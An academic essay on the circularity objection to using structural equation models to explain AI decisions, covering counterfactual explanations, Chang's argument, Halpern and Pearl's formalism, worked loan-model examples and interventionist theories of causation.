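# The circularity problem in causal models of AI decisions: whether the variables must be known in advance

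## Structural equation models and the task of explaining an AI decision

A structural equation model is a set of variables with their possible values, together with an equation for each dependent variable that gives its value from the values of the others. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers use such models to work out what would have happened had some part of a system been different, and from there what caused what. Researchers have since used them to explain the decisions of AI systems, such as why a system turned down a loan application or made a car brake on an empty road. Someone has to choose the variables and write the equations before the model can answer any question. The circularity problem is the charge that a structural equation model of an AI decision therefore presupposes the variables and relations the explanation should find.

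### AI decisions and opaque networks

In this literature, an AI decision is the output that a system computes from an input. Chang (2020), in *Can Counterfactuals Provide AI Explainability?*, writes this as S(x) = d, where S is the system, x the input and d the output. The input nearly always consists of several features, x = ⟨x₁, x₂, …, xₙ⟩. A feature might be the applicant's income in a bank's system, or a single pixel of the camera image in a self-driving car. S is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and the word "decision" does not imply that the system deliberates. To explain a decision is to say why S gives d for this particular x.

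Many current systems compute the function with a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that nothing about this procedure is mysterious. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that the trained network is also fully transparent in the sense that anyone with access to it can read every weight, even if there are billions. But the reader cannot tell from the weights what algorithm the network has learned or how the weights carry it out.

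Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggested why the weights help so little. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and people seem to understand a thing only when they can state it compactly. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 ways, yet a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody had found such rules for Go. Researchers also could not easily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifying photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people still could not interpret the compressed versions. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, still wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

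Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about whole networks, though. A single output may have a short explanation even if the network that produced it has no short description.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions one at a time without examining the network's internals. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the lender would have made an offer if the income had been £45,000. Chang retells the case with an income of $45,000. The general form is that the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and would have returned p′ if those variables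 had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged.

The method for finding such statements turns training around. Training holds the examples fixed and searches for good weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights w fixed and search for a new input x′, near the actual input x, on which the network's output comes out at a chosen target y′. They look for the x′ that minimises

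λ · (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f_w(x′) is the output on the new input and d measures how far x′ has moved from x. The squared term is large when the output misses the target. The procedure solves for x′, raises λ so that misses cost more, and solves again until the output is close enough. Different random starting points can lead to different x′, and each can serve as an explanation.

The explanation depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues showed this on a small network, with 40 hidden units and 941 weights, that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for the prediction to equal the average. With ordinary squared distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grades span a much narrower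 range than exam scores and even an extreme change in them counts as small. It gave one student a grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, both impossible. They then divided each feature's change by its typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation) and summed the absolute results. With this measure, the grade average stayed the same, and one student's explanation became an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. For the two students whom the data recorded as black, the nearest change also switched race to white, which is evidence that the output depended on race. However, race may affect an output even when the nearest change doesn't alter it.

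European law has moved towards explanations of this kind. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on one of its judgments, concerns a customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she had a right to learn which of her data the check had used and how. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and said that merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough. An expert appointed by the Austrian court went further and wanted something close to a set of equations. According to the Court of Justice's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert wanted the mathematical formula, the customer's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive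 the same value.

In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) give a good argument for wanting the equations. They imagine a Mr Jones, aged 45, a graduate with an income of $32,000, whose loan application would have succeeded at $35,000. That fact does not show whether the output responds gradually to income or jumps at exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough had he enrolled on an MBA. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they conclude that a satisfactory explanation needs an equation relating the output to the features, as well as the counterfactual instances that the equation supports. An applicant who only wants to know what would have secured the loan may be content with the single instance. But as Chang points out, a bank that wants to raise its income threshold needs to know how the system gets from income to refusal, and the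 single instance does not show this.

### The definition of a structural equation model

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, set out a formal definition that *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still uses. A structural equation model M consists of

- a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine;
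- a function R that gives each variable Y in U or V its range R(Y), the set of values it can take;
- a function F that gives each endogenous variable X an equation F_X, which yields a value in R(X) for every combination of values of the other variables.

U, V and R make up the model's signature, so M = ((U, V, R), F). The variable set is everything in U and V. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. Most work, including Halpern and Pearl's, concentrates on acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given a context, solving the equations in that order gives exactly one value for every variable.

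The equations determine a graph. It has an arrow from Y to X if, with the other variables held fixed at some combination of values, changing Y changes the value of F_X. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

The equals sign in these equations works like assignment in a programming language, with the right-hand side determining the left and never the reverse. This asymmetry matters for interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting X to x means replacing the equation F_X with X = x, and Halpern and Pearl call the altered model M_{X←x}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not) and the flame determines how well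 the meat cooks. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. Replacing the flame's equation with "flame = 1" makes the meat rare but leaves the gas level at 3, because the flame does not appear in the gas level's equation.

The counterfactual "Had X been x, Y would have been y" is then true in a given model and context if Y = y in the solution of M_{X←x}. Evaluating it differs from predicting Y after observing that X = x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer reading and a storm, both effects of atmospheric pressure. A low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but moving the needle by hand does not affect the weather.

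McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a model is purely formal and represents nothing in the world until someone interprets it by assigning real properties to the values of its variables. Each variable's values must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. Different variables must stand for distinct things, so that no intervention represents something impossible.

### A loan model worked through

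Chang offers a small loan model that meets these conditions. It has four variables, each with the values 1 (true) and 0 (false):

- I: the applicant's income is over $45,000
- C: the applicant's credit score is over 650
- P: the system classes the applicant as likely to repay
- A: the system approves the loan

I and C are exogenous; P and A are endogenous. The equations are

P = I AND C

A = P

and the graph has arrows from I and C to P, and from P to A.

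An applicant with an income of $30,000 and a credit score of 700 gives the context I = 0, C = 1. So P = 0 AND 1 = 0, and A = 0, which means the system refuses the loan.

*What if the applicant's income had been over $45,000?* We set I to 1 and leave C at 1. The equation for P is unchanged and gives 1 AND 1 = 1, and the equation for A then gives 1, so the system would have approved the loan. (The word "over" matters, because an income of exactly $45,000 would have left I at 0.) Strictly, I is exogenous, and Halpern and Pearl define interventions only on endogenous variables, so changing I changes the context. McDonald removes the difference by writing each exogenous value as an equation, here I = 0, which an intervention can replace like any other.

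To find out what the system would have decided if it had classed this applicant as likely to repay, we replace P = I AND C with P = 1 and solve the equations again. The result is A = 1, so the system would have approved the loan. Income and credit score keep their actual values, because the intervention affects only variables downstream of P. Wachter and colleagues' search could not have produced this second answer, because it varies input features and P is an intermediate step.

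Both computations take a few seconds. Their brevity depends on what was in place beforehand:

| Supplied before the computation | In the loan model |
|---|---|
| The variables | Income, credit score, likelihood of repayment and approval; nothing about age or address |
| Their ranges | Two values each, with cut-offs at $45,000 and 650 |
| The dependencies | I and C affect P; only P affects A directly |
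| The form of the equations | AND for P, a plain copy for A |
| The context | I = 0 and C = 1 for this applicant |
| The interpretation | Which state of the system counts as P = 1 |

An error in any row can change an answer, sometimes without changing the model's prediction for the decision that needs explaining. A second applicant has an income of $30,000 and a credit score of 600, so I = 0 and C = 0, and the system refuses the application. Had the income been over $45,000, P would have been 1 AND 0 = 0, and the system would still have refused. If the modeller had written OR instead of AND, the graph would be the same, and so would the prediction for the actual case, since 0 OR 0 = 0. But the answer to the income question would change, because 1 OR 0 = 1. A model that leaves out P and sets A = I AND C gives the original answers about income and credit score, but the question about likelihood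 of repayment cannot be expressed in it.

Halpern and Pearl count the choice of variables among the modeller's nontrivial decisions, and only events that the chosen variables can express can be causes or effects in the model. Designers of early expert systems made similar choices. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a system that justifies a tax cut by pointing to high inflation and a trade deficit. Before the system ran, people had already decided what counts as high inflation and why those two conditions call for a tax cut. Nobody makes the corresponding decisions for a trained network. Its developers choose the input features and the form of the output, and training determines how the network gets from one to the other.

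### Causes in the system and causes in the world

A structural equation model of a loan decision can describe either how the system gets from an application to an output or the applicant's world, in which education affects income, income affects where people live, and losing a job can lead to default. The same terms appear in both kinds of model. A postcode may influence the output because the network gives it weight, even though moving house does not improve a person's ability to repay. An illness may cause a default but have no influence on the output because no input feature records it.

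A model of an AI system alone can give a different answer from a model that also includes how the system's inputs affect one another. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI), describes a system that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. The applicant's savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit. With an income of 30,000 and a deposit of 20,000, savings are 29,000 and the total is 175,000, so the system refuses the loan. If only the income entry on the form changes, it must exceed 80,000 for the loan to be granted. That figure describes the system, but an applicant who actually earns more also saves more, and so could get the loan with any income above 50,000. At 50,000, savings are 35,000 and the total is exactly 225,000.

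Beckers adds another variable to the example, whether the applicant has a safety deposit box at the bank. People with savings above 1,000,000 take out a box, so everyone with a box qualifies for a loan. A system trained on past cases might pick up this pattern and approve every application that lists a box, whatever the other entries. The box entry would then be a cause of the system's output, even though taking out a box would do nothing for the applicant's finances. Beckers rightly says it would be absurd to advise applicants to take one out.

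Wachter and colleagues explain only the system's behavior. Their method needs no knowledge of the causal structure of the world and treats the features as if each could change alone, partly because accurate causal models of people's lives are hard to build. White and d'Avila Garcez note that this limits the method's use as advice, because someone who acts to change one feature often changes others too. The method still describes how the system's output depends on its inputs.

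There is some disagreement about whether that dependence is causal. Beckers reserves causal models for the world and considers measures of association appropriate for explaining the system's own behaviour. White and d'Avila Garcez hold that the values of the features cause the output. Their view seems right, because anyone who can run the system can change one feature's value, keep the rest fixed and see whether the output changes, which is an intervention in the sense defined above.

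The circularity problem concerns the causes of the network's output. Knowing why borrowers default does not solve it, because the network may compute its output from quantities that no economist would pick. An investigator can test an input feature by changing its value and running the system again. To test an intermediate variable such as P in the same way, the investigator would first have to know which of the network's units, if any, carry it.

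## The argument that the explanation presupposes what it should find

The builder of the loan model could use it to answer a question about P because they already knew that the system judges likelihood of repayment and how that judgement leads to approval. Nobody starts out knowing this about a trained network. Chang argues that using structural equation models to explain AI decisions is therefore circular.

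### Chang's argument

Chang reaches the circularity problem by comparing two accounts of what a counterfactual means. In the first, possible worlds semantics, "an income of $45,000 would have secured the loan" means that the system offers the loan in the most similar possible worlds where the applicant earns $45,000. Wachter and colleagues' search fits this account, since each altered input describes such a world. But the result does not show how the change leads to the decision. Chang's example is a chess program that would have moved its knight if the opponent's queen had been in play. A player whose opponent has lost the queen cannot derive a strategy from that counterfactual alone.

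On the second account, one evaluates the counterfactual in a structural equation model and can follow the change from variable to variable. Chang finds this more promising for anyone who wants to correct a system, improve it or learn from it, and then objects that the model has to come from somewhere. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To evaluate a counterfactual in this way, one needs a structural equation model of the system.
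2. To build the model, one must know the relevant variables and how they depend on one another.
3. People want explanations of AI decisions because they do not know these variables and dependencies.
4. So the people who need the explanation cannot build the model that would provide it.

The argument is strongest as half of a dilemma. Possible worlds semantics needs no model, but with it the bank does not learn how the system gets from income to refusal. A structural equation model shows this, but the bank must already know enough about the system to write the model.

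Chang also asks how anyone would know that a model is complete. The essay does not pursue this question, but one of its examples shows the difficulty. Robert is old and has a low income, and a biased system would refuse him for either reason alone. It would still refuse him if only his age changed, so that test does not reveal the bias. Suppose an auditor writes R = max(L, O), where R is refusal, L is low income and O is old age. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, roughly, a factor can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other variables were set differently. Refusal depends on age if Robert's income is set high, and on income if he is set to be young, so both facts count as causes.

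Now suppose that the system checks income first and considers age only if the income passes. A model of this needs two more variables, X for "the income check triggers refusal" and Y for "the age check triggers refusal":

X = L

Y = min(O, 1 − X)

R = max(X, Y)

For Robert, X = 1 and Y = 0, and the same definition makes income the only actual cause. Yet both models predict refusal for the same applicants, so the auditor cannot tell them apart by running the system on altered applications. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, analyse the same structure using the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. They conclude that a model can identify the actual cause in such a case only if some variable takes different values depending on which candidate caused the outcome.

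They also suggest a test for whether a model has enough variables. If adding more stops changing the verdict, that is a strong reason to accept the model. But Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that the verdict can alternate between yes and no infinitely often as variables are added, even when each addition preserves the relations among the old ones. Assumptions about which situations are normal can stop the alternation, but the modeller has to supply those too.

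### What the model presupposes

Premise 2 covers the variables, their ranges, which variables depend on which, and the form of the dependence. Mistakes about these affect the loan model differently, and some are much easier to detect than others.

Suppose the real system also refuses everyone over 60, and the model has no variable for age. A 65-year-old with an income of $30,000 and a credit score of 700 applies. The model correctly predicts refusal. It also implies that an income over $45,000 would have secured the loan, which is false.

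Giving a variable the wrong range of values can leave a question without an answer. If the real income threshold is $50,000, then I = 1 ("over $45,000") covers both an applicant on $47,000 whom the system refuses and an otherwise identical one on $52,000 whom it approves, so no equation for P in terms of I and C can be right. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the appropriate range also depends on the other variables. If a stuck door opens only with a solid push, the model needs just two values, a solid push or no solid push. If any push also sets off an alarm, the model needs a third value for an ordinary push.

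Mistakes about dependence can be harder to notice. Perhaps the system calculates likelihood of repayment only to display it to the bank's staff, and decides on approval separately:

P = I AND C

A = I AND C

These equations give every applicant the same P and the same A as the original model. But for the applicant with a low income and a good credit score, setting P to 1 leaves A at 0, whereas in the original model it changes A to 1. Only an intervention on P itself would reveal the mistake.

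Finally, the equation may be wrong even if the arrows are right. There are sixteen possible equations for P in terms of I and C, and in ten of them P depends on both. In the earlier example, the two refused applicants both had low incomes, and only one had a good credit score. If A = P, their refusals rule out eight of the ten, leaving P = I AND C and P = I AND NOT C. These differ on whether a higher income would have helped the applicant with good credit, and a single test application with both values high would show which is correct.

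Once the variables are in place, experiments can supply the form of the dependence fairly easily. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) similarly holds that the equations should be clear if the variables are well chosen, provided that one understands how the system behaves. An investigator studying a trained network starts without that understanding and without well-chosen variables.

### Three meanings of "circular"

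Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, holds that a critic who finds a circle must also show that it does harm, because some circles produce contradictions, others leave a question undetermined, and others are benign. Archaeologists, for example, use historical dates to calibrate radiocarbon dating and radiocarbon dates to check the historical ones. Chang's circle produces no contradiction, so any harm it does must be of another kind. "Circular" can mean at least three things here.

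A definition is circular if it uses the term it defines. This is different from an explanation presupposing what it should find, though Chang treats the two as the same problem when noting that critics have faulted structural equation models for giving a nonreductive account of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock deny that defining actual causes with structural equations is circular, because the equations give the results of all possible interventions and do not depend on what actually happened. For example, P = I AND C holds whether or not anybody has ever applied for a loan. Even if this reply is entirely successful, someone still has to find the equation.

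An inquiry may also need its result before it can begin. In the classic statement of this problem, Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he will search for what virtue is when he does not know, what he will propose, and how he will recognise the right answer if he finds it. Chang's questions about where the model comes from and how to tell that it is complete are closely parallel. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno's worry comes from Socrates' own requirements, not from the idea of someone whose mind is blank. Under those requirements, nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any of its parts, before knowing its definition, so the inquirer has no clues to use. People who have lost their keys are better off because they know what keys are. An investigator of a network is in Meno's position only if nothing short of the finished explanation would help in recognising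 the right variables.

Lastly, a method may be valid but useless to someone who does not already know the answer. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, calls an argument circular relative to a person's evidence if that person needs a justified belief in the conclusion to have a justified belief in the premises. In one example, someone concludes that a football match is taking place, and not a film rehearsal, because Jones has just scored a goal. A spectator who saw only the ball go between the posts has to assume that a match is taking place to count it as a goal. On this view, using the loan model is not circular for the programmer who wrote P = I AND C into the bank's system, but it is for an auditor whose only ground for believing the equation is a prior belief that a higher income would have secured the loan.

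An objection to the model would have to do more than point out that it already contains the answer. Fulmer (2024), in *Is validity circular?*, discusses a worry going back to Mill that the definition of validity makes all valid arguments circular. Yet people learn from deductions, and someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may have no idea that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from them.

Chang's text mainly supports the second meaning, an inquiry that needs its result first. Chang objects that one must know the variables and relations "ahead of time", and adds that anyone who knew them would not need the explanation. This second claim is closer to the third meaning, and it goes too far, because a person could know every equation in a large model and still have to calculate why it refused a particular applicant.

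### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 is false for questions about input features, because Wachter and colleagues' search answers them without a causal model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any black box h has a trivial causal model with a single hidden variable, v₁ = h(U), where U is the input. That model is correct but explains nothing about how h works. The premise must therefore concern a model that contains the intermediate steps one wants to know about.

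One reply is that the system supplies its own variables, so the causal model may already exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and the inputs under study as a structural causal model whose variables are the network's own internal states. Chang anticipates this reply and answers that nobody knows in advance what each neuron means.

Premise 2 is too strong. A modeller can suppose a set of variables and equations, derive what should happen under various interventions, and compare that with what the system does. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once a modeller has made it, the world determines which equations are correct. This suggests a second reply, that modellers can guess variables and test them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want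 researchers to do this openly, by stating which variables they posit, which interventions define the relations between them, and which other explanations still fit the evidence. But modellers need a way to guess better than chance, and Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that they have no general theory of how to choose variables.

A third reply is that an algorithm can learn the variables. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) contrasts structural causal models, which assume that the variables are given, with causal representation learning, in which researchers try to extract them from raw data such as images.

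As for premise 3, ignorance of an AI system is rarely total. Developers usually don't know what the intermediate states stand for or which of them matter. Sometimes only the applicant is ignorant of the rule, because the bank wrote it and has not disclosed it.

The conclusion therefore has to be weaker than step 4. A structural equation model cannot be the first step in explaining a trained network's decision, because its variables must come from another source. However, Chang has not ruled out such a source.

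### Causal models as the foundation of explanation

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) makes the need for a source more pressing. Researchers in explainable AI disagree about definitions, metrics and methods, and many blame the lack of a ground truth against which to check explanations. This position paper argues that the ground truth exists and is the causal model that governs the relevant system. It sorts the field's questions into six: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how the AI model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a specific decision, and why a different input would have changed that decision. One theorem states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six. A second states that it is also necessary, because a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or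 in the probabilities of its exogenous variables, gets at least one answer wrong.

The second theorem follows almost directly from its set-up. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model's, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate but rarely have. The comparison is a reasonable way to set a goal, but it supports Chang's first premise and does not weaken the other two.

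Karimi expects the model to come from concept discovery, which looks for variables that people can understand, and relation discovery, which looks for the causal links between them. For a network's own workings, Karimi regards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, as exact causal discovery. But nobody can follow billions of low-level variables, so researchers still have to group them into high-level ones. Methods that measure a network's sensitivity to concepts chosen beforehand do not solve this, because they cannot find a concept that nobody thought to include. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) has a similar limit, because its method needs concept variables and a reliable causal model of them before it can explain a prediction.

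Discovering causal relations is hard even when the variables are known. Four variables, as in the loan model, allow 543 different acyclic graphs, and ten allow more than 10¹⁸. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this rapid growth and treats the origin of the variables as a further problem. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* reports on a method that trains neural networks on rival causal graphs and keeps the graph whose simulated data look most realistic. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) adds that such methods typically assume a defined intervention for every variable, which real data often lack. Researchers who study a network have an advantage because they can set any of its units to any value, but they still have to work out which units make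 up a variable such as P.

Karimi concedes much of this. The paper grants that it seems to replace the problem of explanation with an equally hard one, causal discovery, but argues that facing that problem openly is better than inventing more methods nobody can evaluate. It accepts that complete causal models are rarely obtainable, that approximate ones refined with users will often have to suffice, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases. It also allows that structural causal models may not be the only suitable framework. They may fit human reasoning poorly, since people think in terms of objects and forces and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there.

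The theorems refer to "the unique true" causal model, yet Karimi concedes that no single division into variables is correct for every purpose. The two claims are compatible only if a model is true relative to a set of variables, and in that case the ground truth is not available until someone has chosen the variables.

Buijsman raises a related worry about structural equations that researchers extract from a trained model. One model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death gave those with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals in its training data had sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. Equations extracted from this model would therefore show asthma as protecting against death from pneumonia. Buijsman concludes that extracted equations may capture the dependencies inside the model and still be wrong about the world, so scientists should treat them as candidates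 for further testing. This objection differs from Chang's because it starts from equations that have already been extracted. For an auditor of the hospital's system, the equation linking asthma to low risk would be a correct and useful finding, since a doctor who relied on the score might send home a patient who needs intensive care.

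## Nonreductive accounts of causation and whether their circularity is harmless

Chang presents the circularity problem as one case of the general complaint that structural equation models give only a nonreductive account of causation. Philosophers have debated this complaint for decades, and many think the circularity is harmless. If Chang is right, their arguments should also apply to causal explanations of AI decisions.

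### Causation without causal notions

David Lewis's counterfactual theory is the best-known reductive account. In *Is Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis a Meta-Philosophical Problem for Theories of Causation?*, Reutlinger (2011) explains that, on this theory, an event c causes a distinct event e if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. Lewis also counts c as a cause if a chain of such dependences runs from c to e through events in between. When c and e both happened, the first condition holds automatically, because no possible world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. Only the second condition then needs to be checked.

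For Lewis, "had φ been so, ψ would have been so" is true if some world in which both hold is closer to the actual world than any world in which φ holds and ψ does not. Closeness is similarity, which depends first on avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then on matching the actual facts exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible, and then on avoiding small local violations. In the barometer example, the closest world where the needle reads differently is one where a small "miracle" moves the needle while the air pressure stays as it was. The storm still comes, so the needle did not cause it. This reasoning refers to laws, facts and similarity, but not to causes.

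Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to reduce causation to agency. They held that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. "Bringing about" sounds causal, but they argued that people know what it is from the experience of acting, before they have any concept of a cause. Their account has difficulty with causes nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates behind the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that the plates' non-causal features resemble those of seismologists' models, which people can manipulate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward objects that a small model can look like the real thing and still miss processes that matter only at full scale. The model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the account still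 relies on the concept of causation it was meant to reduce.

Woodward also points out that a free action can mislead about what causes what. An experimenter might freely choose to set the barometer needle after checking the air pressure, so that low readings still go with storms. A doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because they expect to. To exclude such cases, an agency account has to require that the action doesn't affect the outcome except through the supposed cause, and that the action and the outcome have no common cause. These requirements are themselves causal, so the account no longer reduces causation to anything else.

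### Woodward's definition of a direct cause

Nancy Cartwright ran into the same difficulty with probabilities. Smoking causes lung cancer, but if smokers exercised much more than other people, and exercise protected against cancer, smokers as a group might not have a higher rate. Cartwright therefore held that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is otherwise causally homogeneous, meaning that the other causes of E are held constant. Nobody can apply this criterion without knowing what the other causes are.

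Woodward's definition uses interventions. X is a direct cause of Y with respect to a variable set V if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while further interventions hold all the other variables in V fixed. An intervention variable I for X with respect to Y must meet four conditions:

- **M1:** I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its earlier causes.
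- **M2:** I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M3:** Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also causes I.
- **M4:** I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

M2 rules out the useless drug that works through patients' expectations, and M3 rules out the experimenter who checks the pressure first. All four conditions use causal notions. M1 concerns the causes of X, M2 the effects of I, M3 the causes of I, and M4 requires a list of the causes of Y. Woodward's 2003 book words the fourth condition differently. As Baumgartner quotes it in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, I must be statistically independent of the variables that cause Y by a route that bypasses X, so the condition is still partly causal. Woodward admits that critics who called such theories circular had, if anything, understated their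 case.

The phrase "with respect to a variable set V" also matters. Suppose that

Z = 2X

Y = 3Z − 6X

Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, which adds 6 to Y, but it also directly lowers Y by 6. If the variable set V contains only X and Y, X is not a direct cause of Y, because no intervention on X changes Y. If V also contains Z, X is a direct cause of Y in the same system, because raising X by 1 while holding Z fixed lowers Y by 6.

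### Why Woodward considers the circle harmless

Woodward's main reply is that the definition of "X causes Y" does not use the causal relation between X and Y. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which patients receive a drug. To treat the toss as an intervention, they need to know that it determines who takes the drug, that it does not affect recovery except through the drug, and that it is not correlated with other causes of recovery. They do not need to know whether the drug works. Woodward adds that something like this must be possible, since otherwise nobody could learn about causes from experiments.

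Reutlinger defends the reply by distinguishing a nonreductive analysis from one that begs the question. An analysis that assumed "X causes Y" to explain "X causes Y" would be worthless. But philosophers accept analyses that explain one notion by others of the same family. For example, to hope for something is, roughly, to want it, not to know that it is so, and to believe that it is possible. This analysis is informative even though it explains hope in terms of other mental states. Reutlinger would prefer a reductive account if it covered scientists' causal claims and distinguished between causal structures equally well. He thinks Lewis's account is worse at distinguishing between causal structures.

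Woodward's account also has consequences that other philosophers reject, so it can hardly be empty. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure to water it as a cause, because an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it. Process theorists such as Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe disagree, because they require a continuous physical process that carries energy or some other conserved quantity from cause to effect, and no such process connects the gardener's failure to the plant's death.

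The reply works less well for the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention on X in Pearl's sense leaves every mechanism except X's own unchanged, including the one, if there is one, by which X affects Y. Defining "X causes Y" with this notion would therefore rely on the relation being defined. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock wrote their conditions partly to avoid this, by describing I without mentioning how X affects Y. But Baumgartner classes Pearl among those who take causation as primitive and use it to define intervention, which is circular only if one then uses intervention to define causation.

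In the paper that Chang cites for the general criticism, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer (2016) does not press it either. Schaffer uses structural equation models as the template for an account of grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. Schaffer compares treating the concept of causation as primitive to treating the concept of knowledge as primitive, which philosophers can do while still accepting that the physical facts determine what anyone knows.

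Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, rejects Woodward's defence, arguing that the definitions are viciously circular and cannot tell us what "cause" means. But Strandin keeps part of the theory, a sufficient condition for causation that can support sound inferences from experiments. That condition may be enough for studying an AI system.

### How causal knowledge could begin

Even if the definition never assumes what it defines, it leads to a regress. X causes Y only if some possible I causes X, I causes X only if some possible J causes I, and so on. Henk de Regt and Clark Glymour concluded that Woodward cannot have captured the meaning of causal claims. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, compare the definition with a rule that the successor of any natural number is a natural number. Unless we add that 0 is a natural number,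 the rule doesn't establish that anything is.

However, Gijsbers and de Bruin don't think the regress shows that the definition is wrong. Suppose a law is a rule that the legislature has made into a law, and the legislature is the body that the laws authorise to make them. This may fully define the concept of a law, even though nobody could use it to identify the first law. In their view, the regress doesn't affect the meaning of "cause", but it does raise what they call a problem of genesis: if every causal test requires earlier causal knowledge, how did anyone acquire the first piece?

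Baumgartner argues that the difficulty affects every experiment. To establish by Woodward's definitions that a coin toss is an intervention, researchers must show that it causes treatment. For that they need an intervention on the coin toss, then an intervention on that intervention, and so on. Yet everyone is certain that a coin toss works. A rule of thumb, such as judging from the price that a ring is gold, does not explain this certainty. A chemist can check the rule about price by analysing some rings, but nobody has ever applied Woodward's definitions to a single case in a finite number of steps. Baumgartner concludes that people who trust the coin toss must understand causation in some other way. The regress stops if one takes causation as primitive or defines it without interventions, for example in terms of probabilities.

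One could also assume that a variable is an intervention. In Baumgartner's example, a study of four variables, I, X, Y and Z, finds that any two of I, Y and Z are independent once X is known. Four causal structures fit these data. In one, I causes X, and X causes Y and Z. In the others, X causes I, and the arrows between X and the remaining two variables differ. Assuming that I is an intervention on X leaves only the structure in which I causes X, but this conclusion is no better supported than the assumption.

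Gijsbers and de Bruin trace the concept of cause back to action. A hungry person who kicks apple trees every morning notices that apples fall. If they start kicking trees at random times and the apples still fall, they have some reason to believe that kicking brings the apples down. If they normally yawn before sunset, they can try not yawning and see that the sun sets anyway. These tests require no earlier causal beliefs, and they yield a simple notion of cause that applies only to actions. People later extend it to other causes by looking for changes that are like actions in the relevant ways. These changes are Woodward's interventions. Psychologists have found a roughly similar order in infants. Infants begin to understand the effects of their own actions at about nine months, and ten-month-olds who have practised pulling a cane to get a toy more readily understand someone else doing it.

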